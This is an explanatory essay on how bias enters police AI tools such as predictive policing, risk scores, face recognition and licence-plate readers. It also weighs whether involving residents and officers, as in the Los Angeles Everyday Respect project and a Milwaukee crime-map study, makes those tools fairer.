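# Community and frontline participation in police AI: fairness and the limits of representation

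## How bias enters police AI and why technical fixes fall short

Police AI is software that finds patterns in data and turns them into forecasts, scores, matches or text for police and courts to act on. The best-known complaint is that it most harms the people police already stop and arrest most, in the United States above all Black and poor residents. Developers and public bodies increasingly respond with participation, which means inviting the affected community (the people on whom or about whom police use a tool) and frontline staff (the officers, analysts and judges who work with its output) to help shape the tool. How much participation could achieve depends on where the unfairness comes from and how much of it engineers could remove on their own.

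Most police AI falls into six categories. Place-based crime prediction ranks areas of a city by forecast crime to help commanders decide where to send patrols. Risk scores estimate how likely a particular person is to commit a crime, become a victim of one or miss a court date. Face recognition compares a photograph, such as one from a shop camera, with a database of known faces and returns likely matches. Licence-plate readers photograph every passing vehicle and feed a database that officers can search, typically without a warrant. Body-camera analysis uses language and speech software to study how officers behave in recorded encounters. *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?* (Voigt, Camp and colleagues, 2026) applied it to stops in New York. Report drafting turns the audio from an officer's camera into a written account, which the officer edits and approves. According to *AI is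 writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026), hundreds of US departments already use one such product, Axon's Draft One.

These tools have many stakeholders, meaning people with an interest in how a tool works, whether or not they buy or use it. They include the vendor, the police chief, and the driver whose plate a camera reads.

### Skewed records

Many police AI tools learn from police records, and an offence enters the record only if an officer sees it or somebody reports it. The same offence is more likely to be recorded on a heavily patrolled street than on a lightly patrolled one. The statistician Kristian Lum explains in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) that a model trained on such data learns where police record crime, which may differ a good deal from where crime happens.

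Suppose a city has two districts, Eastside and Westside, with the same amount of crime. Past patrols favoured Eastside, so the database holds 60 crimes from Eastside and 40 from Westside. In each round the city sends out 100 patrols, and every two patrols record one new crime, wherever they go. The table gives recorded crimes in Eastside and Westside under three rules, with Eastside's share of the total in brackets.

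| Rule | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols split in proportion to records | 60 / 40 (60%) | 90 / 60 (60%) | 120 / 80 (60%) | 150 / 100 (60%) |
| All patrols to the district with more records | 60 / 40 (60%) | 110 / 40 (73%) | 160 / 40 (80%) | 210 / 40 (84%) |
| Proportional split, some new records discarded | 60 / 40 (60%) | 72 / 52 (58%) | 84 / 64 (57%) | 96 / 76 (56%) |

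Under the first rule, new data never corrects the old imbalance. Eastside gets 60% of the patrols and therefore produces 60% of the new records, so an analyst who checked the forecast against those records would find it confirmed. Under the second rule, which is closer to how a department uses a list of top hotspots, the error grows every round.

Lum and William Isaac demonstrated the effect with real records in *To predict and serve?* (2016, reproduced in the AI Incident Database). They compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use based on a national health survey. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but arrests clustered in two largely non-white, low-income areas, at about 200 times the level elsewhere. They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a leading vendor, on the police records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents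 at roughly twice the rate of white residents, though the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its forecasts became more concentrated in those places.

PredPol used no data on race, and the company said this guaranteed against civil rights violations. A study of Oakland found that location data still reflected the racial pattern. However, the study did not examine any predictions PredPol had actually issued to a police force, which limits what it proves (The Markup, 2021).

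*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the process as an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each district. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to send a single officer, then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour. When the districts have equal crime, the long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends only on the starting balls. Starting from 60 red balls and 40 black, the red district's share usually settles between 50% and 69%. Starting from 6 and 4, it could settle almost anywhere from 30% to 86%. Nothing in the model corrects the share towards one half, which would match the true split of crime. If the chance of finding crime is 10% in one district and 11% in the other, the second eventually receives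 every patrol.

Ensign and colleagues also found a fix, the third rule in the table. If 60% of patrols go to Eastside, the department discards 60% of the new records from Eastside and 40% of those from Westside. Eastside then keeps 12 of its 30 new records and Westside keeps 12 of its 20, so the shares drift back towards half. In a simulation of two Oakland areas, underlying drug-use rates justified sending 56.7% of patrols to one area. The uncorrected urn eventually sent every patrol there, while the corrected urn settled near 56.7%.

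The repair is a technical success, but it assumes that patrols discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to the true rate. Ensign and colleagues accept that it may fail where this assumption does not hold. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which Akpinar and colleagues used victims' reports instead of arrests. The model still missed hotspots in districts where victims report less, whatever the actual level of crime.

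Semsar and colleagues describe a randomised trial in Los Angeles that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hotspots and days when human analysts did, although the trial did not track long-run feedback. Their own study simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight settings and compared PredPol with ordinary hot spots policing, which sends officers wherever past crimes cluster. Both methods produced feedback. PredPol had the smallest average gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in five or six of the eight settings, depending on the measure, but its bias generally grew faster. The simulation assumes that the police database records every crime and that patrols deter none, so it is better evidence about how the methods behave than about Baltimore. Still, it suggests that dropping the software would not make a city's policing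 neutral.

### A contested choice of what to measure

In the Baltimore study, Semsar and colleagues also found that PredPol's predictions drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when they gave it only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when they gave it all recorded crime. The choice of which crimes the police should look for can therefore reverse who bears the extra policing, and someone would still have to make that choice if the records were cleaner.

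Risk scores involve a similar but less direct choice. Designers want to predict crime, but they cannot observe it, so they use arrests instead. In *When They Hear Us*, a 2020 talk on race and criminal justice algorithms, Okidegbe objects that arrest rates do not reflect offending rates across groups, because racial profiling raises the number of arrests among some of them. She also objects that a tool that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date treats that risk as a fact about the person, when the court might lower it by sending reminders.

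The difficulty is clearest in body-camera analysis, because no existing record states whether an officer was respectful. Developers therefore rely on annotators to label examples, and they use those labels to train or test a model. Before labeling begins, someone must decide what respect looks like at a traffic stop. Everyday Respect, a University of Southern California project on Los Angeles police footage, put that question to residents and officers.

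### Uneven error rates

Even with good records and an agreed target, a tool can make more mistakes about one group than another. Speech recognition is a well-measured case that matters to police because report drafting begins with a transcript. A 2020 Stanford study, quoted in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), tested five commercial systems and found an average word error rate (roughly, mistakes per word spoken) of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups spoke identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to how the systems process sound. The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, warned that such errors could pass into AI-drafted police reports.

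Body cameras add a skew of their own. They sit on the officer's chest, and *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025), a study of body-camera footage, notes that they often capture the officer's voice more clearly than the civilian's. Fradella and White describe a test on a past Australian case in which Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, although on the footage she had said there were no threats. An officer caught the mistake, but officers will not catch all of them. Few cases reach a trial where someone might test the report against the footage, because most convicted defendants have pleaded guilty, often with the officer's written version as the chief record of what happened.

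The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *FRTE Demographics* tracks two kinds of face recognition error by age, sex and race. A false negative fails to link two photographs of the same person, while a false positive links photographs of two different people and can put a stranger on a list of suspects in a police search. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen. Porcha Woodruff, one of the people arrested, was eight months pregnant and was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A better algorithm might have prevented her arrest, but so might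 an officer who compared her with the person in the footage.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Engineers cannot easily correct unequal errors because there are several measures to equalise, and equalising one can make another less equal.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into risk scores in American courts, made the dispute famous. The system wrongly labelled Black people who did not reoffend as high risk about twice as often as white people, according to a summary in Route Fifty's *Criminal Justice Algorithms Still Discriminate*. An invented example shows how this can happen even when a score is perfectly fair by another measure. The example has two groups of 100 people, with different recorded rates of rearrest.

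| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Later rearrested | 50 | 20 |
| Labelled high risk | 40 | 16 |
| Labelled high risk and rearrested | 30 | 12 |
| Labelled high risk but not rearrested | 10 | 4 |

The high-risk label is right 75% of the time in both groups (30 of 40 in group A and 12 of 16 in group B). The tool also identifies 60% of the people whom police later rearrest in both groups (30 of 50 and 12 of 20). A judge could fairly call it unbiased on these measures. But among people who were not rearrested, the tool wrongly labels 20% of group A as high-risk (10 of 50), four times the 5% rate in group B (4 of 80).

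If the developers retune the tool so that the false alarm rate is 10% in both groups, while it still catches 60%, group A has 5 false alarms and group B has 8. The label is then right for 30 of the 35 people flagged in group A (86%) but only 12 of the 20 flagged in group B (60%), so the label a judge sees is less reliable for defendants in group B.

Better engineering will not get round this, short of a tool that raises no false alarms at all. The quantities are tied together:

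false alarm rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × detection rate

A group's base rate is the share of its members whom police rearrest. Precision is the share of people flagged by the tool whom police rearrest, and the detection rate is the share of rearrested people whom the tool flagged. If the tool has the same precision and detection rate for groups with different base rates, its false alarm rates for those groups must differ.

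The base rates also come from police records. Suppose that 50 people in each group reoffended, but police patrolled group B so lightly that they caught only 20 of its reoffenders. Then 30 of the 80 people in group B recorded as not reoffending did reoffend but were never arrested, and every rate in the example is wrong for that group. An auditor using the same database could not detect the error.

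### What statistics cannot settle

Someone therefore has to choose among the measures, and the choice depends on which errors do more harm. NIST's Patrick Grother, discussing the agency's 2019 study of face recognition, said that a false negative may only mean a second try at unlocking a phone, while a false positive in a search of many faces puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny. A detective with an unsolved assault may weigh those errors differently from a man who resembles the suspect, and British disputes over thresholds for police face searches are about how to weigh them. Okidegbe adds that pretrial scores leave out the harm done by detention, which can damage a defendant's health, income and family, and in turn the safety of the neighbourhood the defendant returns to.

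Police technology can be unfair even when it makes no errors. In November 2025 a federal judge unsealed the locations of 614 licence-plate cameras in Hampton Roads, Virginia. Keener, Finn and Baird (2026), in *Surveillance Inequality*, mapped them against census-style profiles of race and poverty and found that predominantly Black and high-poverty neighbourhoods had a disproportionate share. The mapping cannot show why police chose those locations. A department might say it places cameras where crime is reported, but that raises the problem with records again. The disparity would remain even if every camera read every plate perfectly, because it comes from deployment, meaning how a tool is put to use, including its purpose, location, settings, permitted users and end date. Residents often cannot check where the cameras are. Police in Louisville, Kentucky, have nearly 200 plate readers in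 operation and refuse to release their locations, citing public safety, according to the public radio station WKMS (2026).

Bias can also enter through the search terms police use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, analysed audit logs and found that more than 80 US agencies had used language that perpetuates stereotypes about Romani people in searches of a national licence-plate-reader network, often without mentioning a suspected crime.

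Another question is whether to use the tool at all. Defenders of risk scores argue that judges and officers are biased too, so an imperfect algorithm may still be an improvement. The Baltimore comparison gives that argument some support. Okidegbe replies that software reproduces the old disparities while looking objective, which makes them harder to contest. Both could be right about different tools. Even with a precise estimate of the bias in each option, a city would still have to decide how much policing it wants and what it is willing to have its residents put up with in return.

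These are value judgements, and police departments, vendors and courts currently make most of them. Okidegbe concludes that the communities most affected should design, implement and oversee the algorithms themselves. She asks for much more than public hearings because she finds that where residents can already comment on such tools, their input rarely changes anything.

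## Why participation is expected to make a tool fairer

Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), of the Everyday Respect project, ask for less than Okidegbe does. In *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops*, they describe a language model that takes the transcript of a traffic stop and predicts how respectful people from different backgrounds would find the officer and the driver. They trained it on ratings from police-affiliated annotators (people who had worked in law enforcement), justice-system-impacted annotators (people with a history of arrest or incarceration) and other Los Angeles residents. They write that by engaging diverse stakeholders and reflecting their perspectives, they are "working explicitly to increase fairness". Their experiments measure how closely the model's ratings and explanations match the annotators' own. They don't measure whether drivers get fairer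 treatment, so the claim that participation increases fairness rests on argument.

There are at least four arguments for expecting participation to make a tool fairer. Each requires something different of the participation, and a project can meet one requirement without meeting any of the others.

### Participants know things developers do not

People affected by a tool, or by the policing it serves, know things its designers don't. The research institute Data & Society (2023) argues that AI built without these people is more likely to rest on flawed assumptions, which can cost people pay or benefits. *Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability* (Graham, Alcocer and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the Los Angeles team's interviews. Non-white residents in particular recalled officers asking questions that implied they did not belong in the neighbourhood, so the team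 had annotators look for such questions. An engineer who had only police records would probably not have thought to look for them.

*Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes a larger example from outside policing. In Masakhane, an online community, more than 400 people from over 20 countries built tests for machine translation from English into 39 African languages. Developers who did not speak those languages could hardly have built the tests without them.

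Participation can make a tool fairer only if participants know something relevant to the unfairness, are asked while the design can still change, and are heard by someone with the authority to act who then does so. Any of these conditions can fail. A resident can describe what a search feels like, but cannot tell from experience that a risk score raises more false alarms about one group than another. According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), participation that begins after developers have fixed the objectives and datasets has little power to change the basic choices. Even a better tool can still do harm. Birhane and colleagues give the example of computer vision used to target refugees, which hurts them however well it performs.

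The argument also gives no reason to let participants make any decisions. If missing knowledge is the only problem, a good survey might solve it as well as a seat on a board would.

### Contested concepts need several judges

Whether an officer was respectful depends partly on who is judging. Graham and colleagues therefore reject the assumption of a single ground truth, under which each example has one correct label and disagreement is error. They argue that what was treated as truth in the past tended to be the view of the powerful.

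Two or three annotators rated each of 295 videos, and the researchers estimated how much of the variation in ratings came from the video and how much from the annotator. For ratings of respect and of how threatened the driver or officer seemed to feel, the annotator accounted for a substantial share, in some cases as much as the video or more. In another 903 videos, annotators differed little on whether officers had searched anyone or found contraband. A diverse panel therefore adds much more to a measure of respect than to a count of searches.

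Disagreement between annotators doesn't show that their communities disagree, since one annotator may simply mark more harshly than another. Golazizian and colleagues found that an annotator's group predicted the ratings, while age, gender and race did not. But only two of their 27 annotators had been affected by the justice system, which is too few to show how people with that history see the police. Graham and colleagues think it would probably take hundreds of annotators to fully capture the city's range of views.

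Even with hundreds of annotators, someone has to decide how to handle their disagreements. Suppose the model predicts that police-affiliated annotators would rate an officer's respect 4 out of 5, while annotators impacted by the justice system would rate it 2. A supervisor who averages the scores gets 3, which is neither group's view. A supervisor who looks only at the 4 gains nothing from the wider panel. Participation leads to fairness only if the annotators' ratings reflect real differences between their communities, the model preserves those differences, and the people using the scores give weight to the less powerful group's view.

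The argument is also confined to contested labels. If face recognition picks out the wrong man, he is the wrong man from every perspective.

### People accept rules they helped to make

Participation may also make people more willing to accept a tool. Golazizian and colleagues call their framework "a vital tool for building public trust and procedural legitimacy", but there is little direct evidence for this effect. *The Right to AI* (2025), a position paper that discusses nine participatory projects, reports that participants came to trust algorithmic decisions more and to understand them better. That finding covers only people who took part, and a driver stopped by police has probably never heard of such a project.

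Trust is also different from fairness, and is a sign of it only if people accept a tool because it is fair and reject it when it is not. There are historical reasons to doubt that they do. Birhane and colleagues recall that British administrators in 1920s Africa enforced colonial rule through local chiefs and then claimed legitimacy from the chiefs' participation. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, note that designers have used participatory methods where they expected public resistance to a product, and that international development schemes used them to overcome local opposition. When the goal of participation is acceptance, a survey showing more trust is evidence only that the method worked. It would be more useful to know whether participants could have refused, and what would have happened if they had.

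### The governed have a right to a say

Better knowledge, better labels and public acceptance are all results that people hope participation will produce. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) calls the hope of better results an instrumental motive for participation, and contrasts it with the normative view that including affected people is right in itself. Graham and colleagues supply premises that support the normative view in policing: citizens delegate authority to the state, police officers are its armed agents, and agents should answer to the people they act for. If these premises are correct, residents are owed a say even if they know nothing the engineers don't and their participation changes no error rates.

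On this argument, participation makes the process of reaching a decision fairer, but the decision can still be bad. For example, a city-wide majority could vote for cameras that mostly watch a minority's streets. Anyone who relies on the argument therefore has to say who the governed are. Graham and colleagues name the public as the most important stakeholder. Okidegbe would give control to the communities most affected, who may be a small part of the electorate.

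This argument is also the most demanding, because it requires that people share in the decision itself, including whether to have the tool, and that anyone who speaks for others has a mandate from them. Birhane and colleagues go further. They argue that some matters, such as coercive law enforcement, need the stronger legitimacy of democratic institutions, which participation organised by private companies or parallel bodies cannot replace. On that view, a university's panel of residents could improve a police tool but could not consent to it on the city's behalf.

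### How much power, and on whose behalf

In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which ranks forms of participation by how much power they give citizens. The ladder has eight rungs, grouped into three bands.

| Rungs, from the top | Arnstein's band | What participants get |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen control, delegated power, partnership | Citizen power | A share in the decision, or control of it |
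| Placation, consultation, informing | Tokenism | Information, a hearing or an advisory seat, while officials decide |
| Therapy, manipulation | Non-participation | Attempts to educate them or win them over |

Arnstein wrote that participation without a shift in power "allows the powerholders to claim that all sides were considered". A project can also move between rungs of Arnstein's ladder over time. A researcher's article on the OECD's AI policy site, *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, observes that even highly participatory design often ends at launch, when control returns to whoever built or commissioned the system. Tech Policy Press' *Participatory AI* describes a newer scale, Democracy Levels, which similarly measures how much decision-making power has passed from a single authority to a democratic process.

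The ladder measures how much power participants have, but not whether they are the right people to hold it. A self-appointed community leader with a veto would rank high on it. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several kinds of representation. A person can represent a group by resembling it, as a good sample resembles a population, by pursuing its interests and responding to its wishes, or by being authorised by the group and held to account afterwards. Often a representative meets one of these conditions but not another. A lawyer may act well for clients she does not resemble, and an elected mayor may serve his voters badly. Pitkin argued that people can answer for what they do but not for what they are, so resemblance alone gives a group weak protection.

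When the Los Angeles project pays a woman with an old arrest to rate clips for respect, it hires someone who resembles other people with arrest records in at least that one way. She does not act for them, because the researchers want her own reaction, and she would be doing the job badly if she shaded her ratings to advance the group's interests. No community chose her or can replace her. She reaches consultation at best on Arnstein's ladder. She has some influence over the labels because the team asks annotators for feedback on its definitions, but rating clips gives her no vote on whether the police should have the model.

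This doesn't make her ratings worse measurements, because survey respondents don't need a mandate either. But it would be a problem if the police told residents that their community had approved the tool just because people like her had helped train it.

Other projects represent people even less directly. Delgado and colleagues found teachers standing in for children, and technology company employees for customers of a similar background. Some projects trained models to vote in participants' place. In one, which allocated resources, many participants had changed their priorities by the end of the questioning, and a researcher compared modelling their values to trying to hit a moving target. Even if a participant reconsiders after hearing from a neighbour, the trained model keeps reproducing the old answer until someone retrains it.

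### The charge of participation-washing

Sloane and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" for presenting exploitative or empty involvement as genuine participation. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes labelling data and solving the picture puzzles that websites use to check that a visitor is human, often without consent or pay. Consultation is brief and occasional, while participation as justice requires a long-term partnership that benefits both sides.

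By this classification, annotators are workers, however many of them there are. Birhane and colleagues cite ImageNet, a dataset behind many image-recognition systems, for which more than 49,000 workers in 167 countries helped check roughly 14 million pictures. Researchers often don't mention such contributors when they publish a dataset. Bondre, writing for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, likewise lists data labelling among the kinds of labour that organisations present as community engagement.

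*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) uses a broader definition, counting annotation as participation if one can trace its influence to a change in the system or its governance. The Los Angeles annotators' work qualifies because training on their ratings made the model's predictions more accurate overall. It seems reasonable to say that they influenced the model but did not control it. The project also obtained their consent and paid them, two of the things Sloane and colleagues ask for when participation is work. Consent and payment are matters of fairness to the annotators, though, and not to the people in the footage.

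Sloane and colleagues add that scale is a problem, because a company may consult people in one place early on, then sell the product in many others without paying to consult again. If a vendor sold a respect model trained in Los Angeles to police in Phoenix, the model's ratings there would reflect the judgements of people in Los Angeles.

Birhane and colleagues worry most about who benefits. Companies could use Masakhane's freely shared work to build profitable products and return little to the speakers. In 2018, Māori communities in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, then guarded against such use by refusing to let companies have the data. The people in police footage can't refuse in this way, because the department controls the recordings. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that a police partner may hold an effective veto over what researchers can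 do.

Birhane and colleagues also object that inclusion is not the same as participation. Someone can be included and never speak, and those left out are typically the worst off, who lack the time, literacy or contacts to take part. In a policing project, they may well include many of the people officers stop most.

One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was still better than nothing. That is a reasonable position, because practitioners have limited budgets, participants have limited time, and correcting one flaw is worth doing if a tool will be used anyway. Delgado and colleagues answer that some participation is worse than none, because it can exploit participants, strengthen those who already have power, or displace more substantial participation.

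Which side is right depends on what would have happened without the workshop. If the police would have bought the tool anyway, a two-hour workshop that catches a bad question is a gain. If the city council was undecided and the workshop led it to approve the tool, the improvement has to be weighed against all the harm the tool does, because the tool might not have been adopted otherwise. The reply also suits some arguments for participation better than others. Two hours may be enough to learn something useful, but they do little to satisfy a right to a say if the organisers still make every decision.

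### How much power projects actually give

Delgado and colleagues examined 80 papers that reported using participatory methods in AI design and interviewed 12 of their authors. The table shows how many projects had each feature.

| Feature of the project | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders identified and chose most participants | 74 |
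| Researchers used methods such as surveys, interviews or role-play to elicit preferences or values | 68 |
| The same participants took part more than once | 18 |
| Participants could influence the model itself, such as its features, goals or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Participation aimed to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Community stakeholders took part throughout | 3 |
| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

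In most of these projects, people could comment on how the system explained its output but did not help choose the threshold at which it flagged someone. In police AI, that threshold affects who bears the errors. The zero in the last row is partly due to the review's method, since it covered only AI projects and would have missed any community that had turned AI down. The papers also come from computing conferences and cover fields such as education and healthcare, so they are only indirect evidence about a police department buying a finished product.

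Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023), in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, reached a similar result by applying Arnstein's ladder to recent research. Most of the work informed or consulted people rather than making them partners or delegating control to them. The papers also frequently made it hard to tell how much power participants had.

Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) studied recruitment in 37 projects, chosen for variety, and interviewed five researchers for *RelAItionship Building*. Projects tended to recruit either people who would use the system's output or people who labelled data, and researchers usually made the first approach. One interviewee had left out a group because obstacles such as ethics approval could have added years to the study, and regretted it. Three of the five said that algorithms they had built for non-profit partners were no longer in use after the handover,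 so any influence participants had on the design no longer had a practical effect.

In their review of human–computer interaction research, *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) still describe most participatory AI as performative. They base this judgement on earlier critiques, including Corbett and colleagues', so it should not count as a separate finding.

The most encouraging figures come from *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a catalogue of 131 projects. It classes 39 as led by communities, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance and only six as public consultation. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, which excluded much of what the earlier reviews had counted. The catalogue therefore shows that stronger forms of participation exist, but it can't show how common they are or overturn the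 2023 findings.

All these reviews give better evidence about how much power participants had than about whether the tools became fairer. Birhane and colleagues point out that the benefits of participation are often gradual and hard to attribute, so it might be hard to prove that a project made a tool fairer. The reviews do help show at which stages participants have a say. In Mushkani's catalogue, 85 of the 131 projects involved people in defining the problem, 16 in training the model and nine in developing it.

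## Consulting residents and officers about what to measure

Everyday Respect began by asking residents and police officers in Los Angeles what good communication at a traffic stop looks like, and used their answers to decide what annotators should look for in the footage. The project's stated goal is transparency and learning about how officers and drivers talk to each other. Everyday Respect plans to pursue it in five phases:

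1. Define good communication through surveys, interviews and focus groups.
2. Have a varied group of annotators score footage, and train models on their scores.
3. Apply the models to about 30,000 stops.
4. Study which behaviour leads to a respectful encounter and which leads to escalation.
5. Present the findings to residents and police, and release the tools publicly.

Benjamin Graham, a political scientist who co-leads the project, told the local news outlet LAist that the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) makes roughly a thousand stops a day, so the third phase would cover about a month of stops. By December 2025 the annotators had finished an initial 1,000 stops and the team was training models.

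Everyday Respect won a 2022 award in the US National Science Foundation's Civic Innovation Challenge. In its award summary, the project named the LAPD, a church and several non-profit groups as civic partners, and proposed to develop new police training materials from the findings. Its other funders include Microsoft, Google, the philanthropy Arnold Ventures and the university.

Designers usually treat the people who buy and use a product as its most important stakeholders. Police departments are the buyers and users of police AI, so vendors have a financial reason to build what departments want and little reason to ask anyone else. *A Multi-Perspective Machine Learning Approach to Evaluate Police-Driver Interaction in Los Angeles* (Graham, Brown and colleagues, 2024) argues that everyone who deals with police officers is a stakeholder too. It calls its method community-informed rather than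 community-led because researchers make the final design decisions.

### The interviews and the survey

The interviews and focus groups ran from May 2022 to December 2023. Residents and community organisations gave their views on communication with the police, and current and former officers explained how they thought officers should communicate. The researchers also interviewed LAPD leaders, read the department's training materials, attended traffic-stop training at its academy and rode along with officers. The training materials gave the researchers a separate standard, because an officer can follow department procedure and still say something residents dislike.

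The survey reached many more people, with 2,058 Los Angeles residents giving complete answers through an online panel in November 2023 and June 2024. Respondents imagined that an officer had pulled them over for a reason such as speeding on a local road. They then described in their own words how they would and would not like the officer to communicate and act.

Software grouped the answers by similarity of meaning, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a label and a short description for each group. A second model assigned a group to each answer that the software had left ungrouped. This method makes thousands of free-text answers manageable, but it favours concerns that many people share, and an unusual request could end up under a more common heading.

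Golazizian and colleagues call the survey representative. Graham and colleagues are more careful, explaining that they did not draw a representative sample but weighted the answers to match the city by age, race, education and income. If a group makes up 20% of the city but only 10% of respondents, each of its members' answers counts twice. Weighting can't supply the views of people who never join online panels, and police may stop those people more or less often than panel members of the same age and race.

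People mentioned respect more often than any other feature when they described a good stop. Racial groups wanted much the same respectful treatment, but often for very different reasons and with different worries about what might happen without it. Graham and colleagues take this finding from *Police as Policymakers* (2026), a study by Michael Sierra-Arévalo, José Alcocer and others on the project, first circulated as a working paper in 2025. Two drivers might both want a polite officer, for example, one simply because they dislike rudeness and the other because they take a raised voice as a sign that the stop may turn violent. A survey that only asked whether respect was important would record the same answer from both.

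People agreed on respect in general but disagreed about particular behaviour. Golazizian and colleagues report that people held different and often conflicting preferences about the same ways of communicating.

### From answers to labels

The team turned what it heard into items for annotators to record. The table shows some of the main ones.

| Concern | What annotators recorded |
|---|---|
| Officers treating drivers as outsiders in a neighbourhood | Questions or remarks implying that the driver did not belong there |
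| Investigative questions and searches | The officer's questions, the driver's responses, and whether the officer sought consent to search |
| Fear during the encounter | Fear shown by the officer and by the driver at the beginning, middle and end of the stop |
| Verbal abuse | Insults and verbal attacks by either side |
| Respect | A rating from 1 to 5 for each side, at 30-second intervals and for the stop as a whole |

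The full list covers 73 actions by officers and 46 by drivers, according to Everyday Respect's *Studying Officer-Driver Interactions Using Bodyworn Camera Footage & AI* (2025), a presentation to the city's Police Commission.

According to the presentation, the remarks about belonging that residents complained about may also be appropriate and effective investigative questions. An officer who asks "What brings you to this area?" may be following up a suspicion, while the driver takes the question to mean that people like him don't live there. The team records the remark separately from any judgement about it, which leaves both interpretations open.

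Officers also influenced the list. In interviews they often emphasised how much verbal abuse they receive, and the team measured insults from both sides. In the first results, insults by officers and by drivers were both more common in stops with a search, and neither varied with the driver's race. If the researchers had consulted only residents, they might have measured only officers' insults.

The items on fear came out of the interviews. Because annotators record fear at three points, researchers can test whether a frightened driver grows calmer after an officer behaves respectfully, which one overall score for the stop would not show. Similarly, a record that a search took place does not show whether a driver who agreed to it felt free to refuse or thought that refusing an armed officer was dangerous.

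Another item, whether the officer gives a reason for the stop, draws on procedural justice, the theory that people judge authorities partly by how fairly those authorities treat them. Since January 2024, California has required officers to state the reason before they begin questioning. The sampled stops date from September 2021 to August 2022, so an officer in the footage who gave no reason was not breaking that law, though a resident might still find the omission disrespectful.

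Golazizian and colleagues also drew on the consultation for the criteria they used to compare the model's explanations with the annotators', such as whether an officer checks that the driver has understood and makes clear when the driver is free to leave. The researchers combined residents' views with police training materials and academic research, so it is hard to tell which criteria would have been missing without the residents. The evidence that consultation changed the measures is clearest for fear and for the remarks about belonging.

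### What people in Milwaukee asked about a crime map

The Los Angeles survey asked people about the conduct of a stop, while a study in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, let people try a police tool and then discuss whether police should use it. For the Milwaukee study, *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) recruited 60 people in 2019: 39 community members without relevant technical experience, 14 people with a background in software or data science, and seven law enforcement officers.

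The researchers built an interactive map from public records of robbery, larceny and vehicle theft. The map treats each recorded crime as a small mound centred on its location, adds the mounds together and colours the highest areas as hotspots. A setting called the bandwidth controls how wide each mound is. The same two clusters of thefts, a few streets apart, may appear as separate hotspots when the bandwidth is narrow and as one hotspot when it is wide.

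Participants estimated the number of hotspots on three maps of increasing complexity. They then placed five circles, each standing for the area one patrol car could cover, where they thought police should go. They could also change the settings to produce new maps. Afterwards the researchers interviewed participants about the fairness of such tools and how police should use them.

Many community members questioned the purpose of the map. One suspected it meant "putting the police where they can make the most money" instead of where they could control crime and danger. Another thought police should concentrate on violence and harassment rather than theft, which challenged the researchers' choice of crimes. Others asked whether more police would make a neighbourhood safer at all. A participant with technical training pointed out the feedback loop between patrols and police records.

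The residents had mixed views of the map. Several thought it could help people choose a home or a school district, and one offered to share personal data to keep it current. Some said that seeing how police might allocate patrols made them trust the process more. Residents also learned by changing the settings that a hotspot is an estimate that depends on the user's choices.

Haque and colleagues had expected officers to experiment with the map the most, but none of the seven changed the default settings, even when the researchers urged them to. They studied the first map closely and matched it to streets they already knew. One officer said that such algorithms usually give "some satisfactory outcomes". The researchers interpret this behavior as anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first information one sees.

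That is a plausible reading, but the officers also said the map lacked things they needed, such as district boundaries, links between types of crime and information from investigations. They may have left the settings alone because none of the settings supplied these. Officers placed their patrol circles close together so that colleagues could reach each other quickly, while most other participants spread them out to cover more of the city. The map could not show how far away an officer's backup was.

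Officers also knew about problems in the data that few residents would see. One explained that callers sometimes report a person as suspicious but can give no reason, which usually means "walking while black". The department must still send someone. Some departments feed those calls into live crime maps, so callers' prejudice can influence where officers go next.

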